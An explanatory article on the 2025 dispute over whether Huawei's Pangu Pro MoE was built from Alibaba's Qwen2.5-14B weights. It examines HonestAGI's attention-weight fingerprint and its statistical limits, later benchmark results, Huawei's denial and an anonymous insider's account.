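# HonestAGI and the allegation that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen

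## Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B before the dispute

Pangu Pro MoE is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a pseudonymous group called HonestAGI alleged in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) that Huawei had built the model from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. Huawei denied this. The allegation mattered because Huawei had presented the model in the technical report *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) as evidence that its own Ascend chips could train a leading model of that size.

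### Inside a transformer layer

Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's number identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of 5,120 numbers in both models that represents the token inside the network. The list passes through 48 layers, each of which adds to its values, and a final matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

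A layer has two working parts. The first is attention, through which tokens draw information from one another. It uses four matrices, known by the letters Q, K, V and O for query, key, value and output. For a token with the list $x$, the layer computes

$$q = xW_Q + b_Q, \qquad k = xW_K + b_K, \qquad v = xW_V + b_V$$

The layer compares the token's query $q$ with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to average the values $v$. The O matrix maps that average back into the running list. The $b$ terms are biases, short lists of learned numbers that the layer adds regardless of the token. Many model families, including Meta's Llama, leave them out. The layer runs this procedure in many parallel "heads", and several query heads can share one key head and one value head to save memory.

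The other working part, the feed-forward network, handles each token separately. It expands the list of 5,120 numbers into a longer one, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 5,120. It holds most of the weights. In Qwen2.5-14B, the longer list has 13,824 entries, and the network's three matrices contain about 212 million weights per layer, compared with about 63 million for attention.

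Before each of the two parts, the layer rescales the list to a standard size and multiplies every position by a learned normalization weight. Each rescaling uses only 5,120 of these weights. Training usually starts them all at one, but starts the large matrices from random numbers. Two models trained from separate random starts can therefore have similar normalization weights simply because those weights began at the same value, even if their large matrices have the same shape but nothing in common entry by entry. Researchers use the term weight homology for the relation between two models whose weights descend from the same starting weights, and they call a measurement meant to reveal such descent a fingerprint.

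### How a dense model could become a mixture of experts

Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small matrix, called a router, that sends each token to only a few of them. This allows a model to have many more weights with little more computation per token. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba built its own MoE models by replacing the standard feed-forward networks with layers of experts and a router.

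An MoE can keep the attention part of a dense model unchanged, so a developer can build one from a working dense model. In this process, called upcycling, the developer assembles the larger model from the smaller one's weights and then trains it further. Huawei's published dimensions allow a worked example of what a hypothetical conversion from Qwen2.5-14B would take.

1. Copy the attention matrices, their biases and the normalization weights of all 48 layers. This carries over about 3 billion weights intact.
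2. Cut each layer's feed-forward network into experts. An expert in Pangu Pro MoE is only 1,344 entries wide, so Alibaba's 13,824 entries yield ten slices with 384 entries left over. Pangu Pro MoE has 68 experts per layer, so the developer would need seven copies of the network, and would shuffle the entries or randomize some of them to keep the duplicates from staying identical.
3. Add a router to each layer, starting from random numbers.
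4. If the new model has its own tokenizer, build a new embedding table and output matrix. Rows for tokens that occur in both vocabularies can come from the old model; the rest start fresh.
5. Train the assembled model on new text. The cut-up experts recover from the surgery and grow apart as the router sends them different tokens.

Step 5 is continued training, which is further training of an already trained model. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so everything the model learns takes new computation. Upcycling is attractive because it saves computation.

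The example also indicates that traces of the old model would be easiest to find in the attention weights, which carry over whole. The feed-forward weights are sliced and possibly reshuffled, so they have no simple one-to-one match to their origin. However, attention accounts for only about 3 billion of the finished model's 72 billion weights.

### What Huawei reported about its model

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Huawei's Pangu Team devoted much of its May 2025 report, *Pangu Pro MoE*, to the uneven workloads such models create across chips. Together, the experts are too large for one chip, so engineers spread them over several. An ordinary router picks the highest-scoring experts regardless of which chips hold them, which leaves some chips overloaded while others are idle. In the team's example, a router choosing 8 of 24 experts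 across four chips gives one chip four experts to run and another none.

The team measured this with an imbalance score. If $T_i(X)$ is the number of expert computations that chip $i$ performs for a batch of tokens $X$, the score is

$$IS(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\left[\max_i T_i(X) - \min_i T_i(X)\right]$$

A score of zero means every chip does the same amount of work. The team simulated randomly choosing 8 experts from 64 spread over eight chips, for a batch of 16 tokens, and found some imbalance almost every time.

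Huawei's remedy, the Mixture of Grouped Experts, divides the experts into equal groups, typically one group per chip, and makes the router choose the same number from each. Pangu Pro MoE has 64 experts in eight groups. The router scores all 64 and activates the highest-scoring one in each group, so the imbalance score between chips is always zero. Four additional shared experts process every token. The router could still favour one expert within a group, so the team added a penalty during training to discourage that.

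Huawei says the chips also shaped the model's dimensions. Its engineers simulated candidates on two Ascend products for running models, the 300I Duo and the 800I A2. The candidates had widths between 4,096 and 8,192, between 40 and 64 layers, and 60 to 80 billion weights in total. After the engineers used their expertise to shorten the list, the team adopted the configuration that came out fastest.

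The team reported training Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens in three phases. A general phase of 9.6 trillion tokens covered broad knowledge and language. A reasoning phase of 3 trillion raised the share of science, mathematics and code, and included synthetic worked solutions to hard problems. A final "annealing" phase of 0.4 trillion used the highest-quality data, about a fifth of it in the form of instructions. The team then fine-tuned the model on example answers and applied reinforcement learning. They wrote that the result outperformed several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

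According to the report, all of this ran on about 4,000 Ascend processors, each rated at 256 trillion half-precision operations per second. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training on 13 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The processors would finish that in roughly 15 days at their full rating, or about five weeks at 40 percent of it. The claimed run is therefore plausible on that hardware, but this is not evidence that it started from random weights.

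The Decoder reported in *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series* that Huawei had published the weights on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, with basic code for running the model. This made Pangu Pro MoE an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and examine its weights. Outsiders could not have tested the allegation otherwise. Huawei's model card, *盘古 Pro MoE*, lists 15 trillion tokens of training text, while the technical report lists 13 trillion. The card also names the licence, Huawei's own Pangu Model License Agreement. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion, buyucu's *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*, read that licence as barring use in the European Union.

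### Qwen2.5-14B and how the two compare

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B in September 2024, after training the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the model has 14.7 billion weights, 13.1 billion of them outside the embeddings, and its attention layers have biases on Q, K and V. Huawei's configuration table has no entry for biases, so it can't be used to compare the models on this feature. Qwen's repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive and widely used.

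The dimensions below come from the two technical reports and, for Qwen's widths and head size, from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The programming models in that report take their architecture directly from Qwen2.5.

| | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Query heads | 40 | 40 |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 8 |
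| Head size | 128 | 128 |
| Feed-forward width | 68 experts of 1,344 | 13,824 |
| Vocabulary | 153,376 | 151,665 |

The two models have the same attention dimensions, so each Q, K, V and O matrix has the same shape as its counterpart, and a developer could copy the matrices from one model to the other layer by layer without resizing them.

The five matching rows are weaker evidence than they appear. A width of 5,120 and a head size of 128 lead to 40 query heads, since 40 times 128 is 5,120. The combination of width, head counts and head size was also common. Hui and colleagues list the same values for Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model, which has 64 layers. The 14-billion model differs in having 48 layers. Engineers who knew the popular configurations and were looking for a fast one could have arrived at these numbers on their own, although reusing Qwen's weights would also have required them.

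The vocabularies differ. Alibaba's has 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens, which mark such things as the end of a text. The embedding table is somewhat larger than the vocabulary, which the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) attributes to the needs of training on many machines. A configuration file for a Qwen2.5-14B derivative on Hugging Face has 152,064 entries. Neither figure matches Huawei's 153,376, and Huawei's team described its tokenizer as its own design. A different tokenizer rules out a wholesale copy of the embedding table, but not a copy of the layers.

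### What was at stake

The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen2.5-14B would have allowed Huawei to build on the model. It lets anyone modify a work and distribute the result, commercially or otherwise, provided they include the licence text, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may also put their own licence on the derivative. Huawei could therefore have upcycled Alibaba's model, named it as the source and released the result under the Pangu licence.

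HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had reused Alibaba's model without disclosing it. If so, Huawei would have left out the attribution that the licence requires and given a false account of the model's provenance, the record of what a model was built from and by whom. It is less clear how far a court would enforce the licence. An automated process produces the weights, and *How to choose open source license*, a guide from SwanLab, which makes software for tracking training runs, points to considerable uncertainty over whether copyright covers them. Borrowing published dimensions or open-source code would be a different matter, because neither contains anything that Alibaba's model had learned.

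The claim about its chips probably mattered more to Huawei than the licence. US export controls had cut the company off from advanced American AI chips, and Kaohoon International's *Huawei Open-Sources AI Models to Strengthen Domestic Chip Ecosystem amid US Curbs* placed the June release within a campaign to build a complete Chinese alternative. Bruegel's *Stack battles* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in attracting users to such an alternative: developers stay with Nvidia's CUDA software because rewriting their code is expensive and performance elsewhere is uncertain, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. A competitive model trained entirely on Ascend chips would give them a reason to switch. Huawei's research lab called Pangu Pro MoE the world's first model of its kind trained on Ascend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models*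 (2025). Liang and Li recalled in *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal* that the release at first drew praise as a landmark.

Upcycling would have weakened that argument without refuting it. Ascend processors could still have run trillions of tokens of continued training on a 72-billion-parameter model, which is a considerable engineering feat. But the model would have started with much of the benefit of Alibaba's training, so its benchmark scores would not show what training from scratch on Ascend could achieve.

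## The HonestAGI paper and the criticism of its method

### The group and its repository

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* lists six people with no university or company affiliation. They signed as the "Honest AGI Community", gave an Outlook email address, and declared no outside funding or competing interests. zhangxinyue (2025), in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, described a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, which is hard to reconcile with the six names on the paper.

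The group posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in early July 2025. zhangxinyue dates the GitHub version to 4 July, four days after Huawei released the weights. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, that repository was gone by 7 July, but a copy survived in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Another GitHub account then re-uploaded the material, with a note that the original had "inexplicably disappeared". This second repository became read-only on 31 July. None of these sources identifies who removed the original. The arXiv version stayed up, and later researchers cite it.

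The group's anonymity matters less than it would if its case rested on testimony, because outsiders can repeat its calculation. Determining what the calculation can prove is a harder problem.

### How the fingerprint works

HonestAGI's method reduces each attention matrix to one number, its standard deviation, which measures how widely the entries spread around their average. For a matrix type $M$ (Q, K, V or O) in layer $l$, this is

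$$\sigma_l^M = \operatorname{std}(M_l)$$

Collecting the values from all $L$ layers gives one curve per matrix type, $S^M = [\sigma_1^M, \dots, \sigma_L^M]$. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B each have four curves of 48 points, so 192 numbers summarize about 3 billion attention weights in each model.

HonestAGI chose attention because upcycling directly modifies the feed-forward networks. The group also avoided biases and normalization weights, which a copier could easily alter.

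The next step puts every curve on a common scale by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its own standard deviation:

$$\hat{S}^M = \frac{S^M - \mu(S^M)}{\sigma(S^M)}$$

If two models have different numbers of layers, HonestAGI stretches the shorter curve by linear interpolation. To compare a 32-layer model with a 48-layer one, for example, it joins the 32 points with straight lines and reads off 48 evenly spaced values. The second value lies about two thirds of the way from the first layer to the second.

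The score is the Pearson correlation between the two curves:

$$\rho^M = \operatorname{corr}(\hat{S}_A^M, \hat{S}_B^M) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{S}_{A,l}^M\,\hat{S}_{B,l}^M$$

A score of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on a curve's level or scale, so the normalization step makes the plots easier to read but does not change the score.

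### What HonestAGI found

HonestAGI reported correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. In a grid of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

HonestAGI also tried the method on models whose base model was documented. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had nearly the same curves as Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which Nvidia had fine-tuned to make it. Two reasoning models that outside developers had made from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its curves. The closest parallel to the alleged copying was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion weights. HonestAGI reported that the upcycled model's attention curves remained strongly similar to those of the dense model.

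After examining attention, the group compared the models' feed-forward curves. Those of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were also very similar, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Alibaba model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed substantially. HonestAGI's baseline for independently developed models was weak because it consisted only of that second pair.

After readers responded, HonestAGI added three more comparisons, which survive in the re-uploaded repository for *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*:

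- **Biases.** The Q, K and V biases of the two models followed nearly the same curves, with a spike in the early layers. HonestAGI pointed out that such biases were a distinctive feature of Qwen models up to version 2.5 and that most other open models had dropped them.
- **Normalization weights.** The weights applied before attention followed similar trends in both models, unlike those of two other Alibaba models.
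- **Activations.** HonestAGI ran about 8 million tokens from The Pile, a public text collection, through the models and measured the size of the internal values at each layer. Pangu Pro MoE again resembled Qwen.

The biases are the most interesting of the three because their presence in Huawei's model is part of its design and can be confirmed without any correlation. A developer could adopt that design without copying any weights, though, so the biases limit the possible explanations but don't prove copying. The normalization weights are weaker evidence because they share a starting value. HonestAGI itself noted that activations commonly grow with depth in models of this type.

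The group argued that so many similarities could not all be coincidences. But the six matching curves are not independent evidence, because a shared training recipe could shape several of them at once. The group also mentioned messages from self-described Huawei insiders, whom it could not identify.

### Similar curves without shared weights

zhangxinyue reported that commenters on Chinese forums such as Zhihu considered standard deviations insufficient to establish that two models are related. A toy example with two invented four-layer models shows why.

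| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, standard deviation | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| Model A, normalized | −1.09 | −0.65 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| Model B, standard deviation | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Model B, normalized | −1.18 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

Multiplying the normalized values layer by layer gives 1.28, 0.51, 0.17 and 1.80, which average about 0.94. That is higher than the score for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, yet the two curves have little in common except that both rise. From one layer to the next, Model A rises by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006 and Model B by 0.001, 0.004 and 0.001, so the correlation between their steps is exactly zero.

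Real models may well share such trends. Developers tend to use similar starting values and optimizers, so layers at the same relative depth could develop similar spreads even in models trained independently. A match over 48 layers is stronger evidence than a match over four, especially if the small bumps line up as well as the overall slope. HonestAGI wrote that the plotted curves were often indistinguishable, which suggests that the bumps did line up. But a single correlation combines the slope and the bumps. Correlating the changes from one layer to the next would have helped to separate them.

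Standard deviation also does not depend on the position of each number in the matrix. A Q matrix in either model has about 26 million entries. Shuffling them at random would ruin the model but leave the standard deviation unchanged.

The test can also miss a copy, so a low score would not have cleared Huawei. In any layer, a developer could double the Q matrix and its bias and halve the K matrix and its bias. The products of queries and keys would stay the same, and so would the model's output, but both curves would change. Using a different factor in each layer would scramble the Q and K fingerprints without affecting performance.

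### Thin validation

A high score means little unless we know how often unrelated models reach it. HonestAGI's main set had 14 models, nine from Alibaba and three from the Llama family. The other two were Pangu Pro MoE and OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model. Apart from Pangu Pro MoE, the comparisons therefore covered only three model families.

The twelve models form 66 pairs, or 65 without the disputed pair. Even if all 65 were unrelated and statistically independent, finding none above 0.927 would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 4.5 percent. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in eleven pairs, so the uncertainty is larger.

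HonestAGI calculated p-values for its correlations. A p-value here is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two curves were uncorrelated. This differs from the probability of such a correlation if the models' weights had separate origins. For two 48-layer models, a correlation of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.04, below the customary limit of 0.05. By that standard, nearly every pair in the ordinary 0.3 to 0.7 range would look significant.

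*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a better-founded approach. Its test simulates many equally plausible versions of each model's weights and checks whether the real pair matches more closely than the simulated ones. On 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. However, this version of the test only works on models with the same architecture, so it could not be applied directly to a dense model and an MoE.

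The documented derivatives show that the curves survive fine-tuning, which usually changes a model lightly, and in one case upcycling, but they don't show what 13 trillion tokens of further training would do. HonestAGI argued that the match with Pangu Pro MoE proved the fingerprint could survive training on that scale. This argument is circular because it assumes that Huawei's model came from Alibaba's. Tong and colleagues' *SeedPrints* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It reports that existing fingerprinting methods are unreliable in large-scale pretraining because the signatures they depend on emerge only after substantial training. By contrast, Zeng, Chen and colleagues' *AWM* (2025) describes a method tested on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs included cases of extensive continued training and of upcycling.

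HonestAGI's paper is also careless in places. It gives Huawei's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, though Huawei's own documents contain the same discrepancy, so the paper may have copied it from them. The errors in the reference list are harder to excuse. The list credits ProFLingo, another fingerprinting method, to eight people, none of whom wrote it; *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) lists its five actual authors. Three other entries have preprint numbers ending in 1234, 1235 and 1236, which look like placeholders. These faults reduce confidence in the paper's survey of earlier research, but they don't affect its measurements.

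### Results on later benchmarks

HonestAGI's method worked better in later tests than its limited validation suggested. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used seven base models and their derivatives to build LeaFBench, a benchmark for fingerprinting methods. They tested HonestAGI's method, which they call PDF (Parameter Distribution Fingerprint), and seven others on 1,937 pairs.

PDF classified 99.6 percent of the pairs correctly. Its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one) was 0.995. It detected 99.2 percent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated ones. It did worst on TinyLlama, the smallest base model, with an AUC of 0.877. HonestAGI had warned that its own fingerprint was less reliable for small models.

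PDF ranked every derivative above every unrelated model when Qwen2.5-14B was the suspected source. One derivative was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-14B on more than five trillion additional tokens. The fingerprint has therefore remained detectable after at least one long run of continued training from the model in dispute.

The benchmark is still an easier test than the Pangu case. Of its 149 model instances, 84 differ from another instance only in prompts, sampling settings or similar conditions that don't change the weights. A method that uses only weights is therefore tested on 65 distinct models, and the largest base model has 14 billion weights. Zhang and Goldstein repeated the PDF scores in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (February 2026) and noted that LeaFBench lacks pruned and upscaled models. Shao and colleagues'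 list of modifications also doesn't include converting a dense model into an MoE. Zhang and Goldstein add that a similarity score such as PDF's needs a calibrated threshold to give a yes-or-no answer, and HonestAGI never set one.

Chen and colleagues put PDF through a different test in August 2026. They sorted pairs of models into three groups and scored each pair.

| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Range of PDF scores |
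|---|---|---|
| Developed independently | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Same series, mostly different sizes | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Same base model, different later training | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

PDF separated the third group from the second perfectly but was poor at telling the first two apart, with an AUC of 0.655 (guessing would give 0.5). Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to several pairs from one series already scoring close to the maximum. That weakness matters less for an accusation of copying, because models of different sizes in one series need not share weights. The high scores among independent models matter more, such as the 0.956 for Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which come from different companies.

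HonestAGI's 0.927 may not be on the same scale as these figures. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as normalized to run from 0 to 1, whereas a correlation runs from −1 to 1. If they left PDF's correlations unchanged, five of the 27 independent pairs scored at least as high as Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. If they rescaled them in the simplest way, 0.927 becomes about 0.964, higher than the score of any independent pair. Either way, it is lower than the scores of all 20 pairs with a common base. Those pairs involved only comparatively light later training, so one might also expect a somewhat lower score from a copy trained on trillions more tokens.

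Chen and colleagues' own measure, Trace, takes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the entries average close to zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends only on the matrix's size, so Trace and PDF should nearly agree on attention matrices. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, PDF gave 0.92 and Trace gave 0.35. Rescaling could explain part of the gap. The rest may come from the feed-forward matrices, which Trace includes and PDF leaves out. If so, unrelated models resemble each other much less in their feed-forward curves than in their attention curves, and HonestAGI's feed-forward comparison, which it treated as a supplement, would be stronger evidence than the widely reported 0.927.

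## Huawei's denial, the Qwen copyright notice and the anonymous insider post

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the research division behind Pangu Pro MoE, denied the allegation on 5 July 2025, one day after HonestAGI posted its paper on GitHub. Early on 6 July, an anonymous author who claimed to work at the lab finished a long post in Chinese that supported the accusation.

### The lab's statement

The lab published its statement on WeChat, according to ICTbusiness' *Huawei Dismissed Accusations of Copying Rival AI Models*. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* translates the central claim as a denial that the model came from "incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Incremental training means continuing to train an existing model, so Huawei was directly denying that it had upcycled Qwen. The Decoder and zhangxinyue paraphrased the statement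 more broadly, as a claim that Huawei had trained the model from scratch, but the sentence Reuters quoted would also be true of a model that Huawei had built from one of its own.

The lab also said that it had developed and trained the model on Ascend hardware, and called it the first large-scale model built entirely on those chips. It claimed "key innovations" in the architecture, chiefly the grouped experts that keep the workload even across chips. Zhang Yushuo (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, quotes the lab as saying that some basic components drew on code from other open-source language models, and that it had "clearly marked copyright declarations" in the source files. Reuters noted that the lab did not name those models.

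Huawei had a reasonable case. *Pangu Pro MoE* had described the grouped router in detail weeks before anyone accused the company, and its engineers could not have taken the router from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model with no router. The reported training run was feasible on the reported number of chips. The tokenizer differed from Alibaba's. HonestAGI had not established how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.927. Huawei had also published the weights, which would have been reckless if it knew that they came from a competitor. This last argument is weaker, because the executives who approved the release may not have known how the engineers had built the model.

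Only the denial of incremental training addresses the fingerprint evidence, though, and it is an assertion. Huawei could have upcycled Qwen on Ascend chips and still added its own router, and correctly labelled code doesn't show where the weights came from. In the passages the press quoted, the lab offered no other explanation for the matching curves.

Training records could have provided one. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token, therefore starts near the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which for Pangu Pro MoE is

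$$\ln(153{,}376) \approx 11.9$$

An upcycled model with a new tokenizer might also start with a high loss, but the loss should fall much faster because most of the model's layers are already trained. Logs can be edited, so saved copies of the model from early in training would be better evidence. An early copy would resemble Alibaba's model more closely than the finished one does if Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B, and should show no resemblance at first if it had started from random weights. The lab said it welcomed "in-depth and professional discussions on technical details", and releasing one early copy would have supported its case more than the rest of the statement did.

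Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and zhangxinyue reported on 7 July that the company still had not commented. Its silence is poor evidence for either side, because Alibaba may have had commercial reasons to stay out of the dispute and had no special access to the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which anyone could download.

### The copyright line in Huawei's code

According to zhangxinyue, HonestAGI's GitHub post also pointed to a line in Huawei's released code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". zhangxinyue called the line leftover metadata but did not identify which files contained it. Huawei's reference to "some foundational components" is no more specific, so it is unclear whether Huawei borrowed a single file or most of the code that defines the model.

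The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, which Huawei admitted, but not that it reused the weights, which are stored in separate files. The code for an attention layer contains an instruction such as "multiply the input by the Q matrix and add the bias", while the weight file contains the roughly 26 million numbers in that matrix. The same instruction works whether those numbers began as random values or as a copy of Alibaba's. A developer who had copied the weights could also have written all the code from scratch and left no notice. In addition, the code Huawei published was for running the model and may differ from the code used to train it.

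The Apache 2.0 licence required Huawei to keep the Qwen copyright line, so its presence is weak evidence that someone hiding a theft slipped up. However, if Huawei did use Alibaba's weights, users could not have learned that from a notice in a code file.

The borrowed code could explain why Pangu Pro MoE has Q, K and V biases like Qwen's, which is one part of HonestAGI's case. Code written for Qwen2.5 has to include those biases, so an engineer who adapted it could have kept them without using Alibaba's weights. The code would not explain why the values of the biases followed nearly the same curves as Qwen's.

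Wang Yunhe, then director of Noah's Ark Lab, reportedly went a little further than the official statement. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *华为多名AI人才离职创业* (2026), Wang wrote on Huawei's intranet that the company had not developed Pangu entirely from scratch, but that its open-source components came lawfully from public communities. This only repeats the official statement if "components" meant code, but it would be close to an admission if the word included weights. The outlet only paraphrased the remark, eleven months later, so it is unclear from the report which Wang meant.

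### The insider's account

The anonymous post, *盘古之殇* (roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu"), appeared in a GitHub repository named True-Story-of-Pangu. A forum copy of *盘古之殇* (2025) is time-stamped the afternoon of 6 July and matches the GitHub version except for a few censored words. The main account therefore predates the later tests that researchers ran on the weights.

The anonymous poster claimed to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and gave details to support the claim. They named the heads of several laboratories and described an organization divided into numbered "columns", in which the fourth built the main language models and the sixteenth was Wang's small-model lab. They recalled being sent to Suzhou for weeks of intensive work, with Saturday shifts, afternoon tea and, once, crayfish. They also gave an early internal code name for the model.

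In much of the post, the author recounts failed or disappointing models. The team first trained on Ascend 910A chips, which at that time supported only fp16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent values above 65,504. The alternative, bf16, is less precise but has a far larger range. Large values are therefore more likely to overflow in fp16 and disrupt training, which fits the author's complaint that runs were less stable. In 2023 the team worked mainly on a 38-billion-weight MoE and a 71-billion-weight dense model, which it then enlarged to 135 billion weights.

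Both dense models had a bad tokenizer. It gave each Chinese character, digit, symbol and space its own token, so ordinary text took far more tokens than necessary and wasted scarce computing power. The team merged two vocabularies and tried to switch the trained models to the new one. The switch failed on the model with 71 billion weights. It worked on the 135-billion one after more careful initialization of the new embeddings and at least a trillion tokens of continued training, but the model got no better. Another dense model, with 230 billion weights, failed outright.

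The author alleged that Wang's small-model lab then stepped in with a model it had secretly built from Qwen. The author called this *taoke*, literally "putting a shell on" something, which here means modifying another developer's model and relabelling it. The author made this allegation about three models and vouched for two others.

| Huawei model | Origin, according to the author | Grounds offered |
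|---|---|---|
| 135B V2 | Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, with added layers and wider feed-forward networks | 82 layers, against 107 in the older Pangu model it supposedly came from; many weight distributions almost identical to Qwen's; code classes still named after Qwen |
| Pangu Pro MoE, 72B | Qwen2.5-14B | Caught up with an established internal model after a few days' training; engineers in another lab knew |
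| One 718B MoE | DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Training jobs loaded weights from a folder named "deepseekv3" |
| 135B V3, released as Pangu Ultra | Trained from scratch | The author's own team built it |
| A second 718B MoE | Trained from scratch | Colleagues built it in parallel |

The post also mentions, more tentatively, a possible case involving a mathematics model. The author says colleagues wanted to report the 135B V2 affair to Huawei's compliance office but managers stopped them, and that more senior managers later learned of the affair and did nothing. The author offered no documents to support these allegations.

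The author wrote that Huawei did train its large models mainly on Ascend chips, although the small-model lab had many Nvidia cards and used them before moving to Ascend. In a later note, they argued that the two models trained from scratch proved that Ascend could support first-rate work. If that is right, Pangu Ultra was better evidence of what the chips could do than the model Huawei was defending.

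### Pangu Pro MoE in the post

The author wrote that the small-model lab had internally described Pangu Pro MoE as an enlarged version of its own 7-billion-parameter model. They said even this would contradict the technical report, and that the lab had actually started from Qwen2.5-14B. Enlarging a Huawei model would be consistent with the lab's denial as Reuters quoted it, but not with the "from scratch" version in other reports.

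The 7B story also weakens the author's argument that it was suspicious for Pangu Pro MoE to match the team's 38B V3 model after only a few days. That speed would be surprising if training had started from random weights, but any competent trained model, including the lab's own 7B, would have provided a head start. If the observation is accurate, it is evidence against training from scratch, but it doesn't identify Qwen as the source.

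The author claimed that the lab kept training the model to "wash" its parameters, using enough computing power to have built a comparable model from scratch. They had heard from colleagues that the lab even trained on deliberately dirty data to remove Qwen's "watermark". The post does not explain what this watermark was. It may have been a habit in the model's answers, such as calling itself Qwen, because simple rescaling could disguise the attention matrices more efficiently than training on bad text.

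The claim about computing power makes the post compatible with the long training run that Huawei reported. It also suggests a motive other than saving money, since a lab under pressure to meet internal deadlines could show good results early and do the expensive training afterwards.

The post is more favourable to Huawei on the tokenizer than HonestAGI was. HonestAGI's update to *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* relayed GitHub comments that the developers had changed the vocabulary, and suggested that they did so to hide the copying. The insider says that Wang's lab created the vocabulary, and that managers chose it for the sake of uniformity after comparing it with one based on Llama's and finding no clear winner. Pangu Ultra, which the insider defends as genuine, uses it too. On this account, the vocabulary could differ from Qwen's without any attempt to hide copying. But the insider's description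 of the 135-billion-parameter model suggests that Huawei's engineers already knew how to fit a new vocabulary to a trained model, which they would have needed to do to reuse Qwen with a different vocabulary.

### How much weight the post can bear

Outsiders could confirm only a little of this. 羊城晚报's *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, confirms that Wang became director of Noah's Ark in March 2025, and 快科技 confirms that he had earlier run its algorithm application department, as the author wrote. Someone following the company closely could have known both facts. The details about the columns, the hotels and the crayfish are more persuasive to Huawei employees than to anyone else. They would show only that the author had worked there, not that the author had seen how the small-model lab trained its models.

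The anonymous author belonged to a rival team and admitted that part of the account came from colleagues. They did not claim to have seen anyone load Qwen's weights into Pangu Pro MoE. They also had a grievance against Wang's lab, which they said had taken their team's data and code and collected the rewards. They declined to release internal records because they feared Huawei would identify them.

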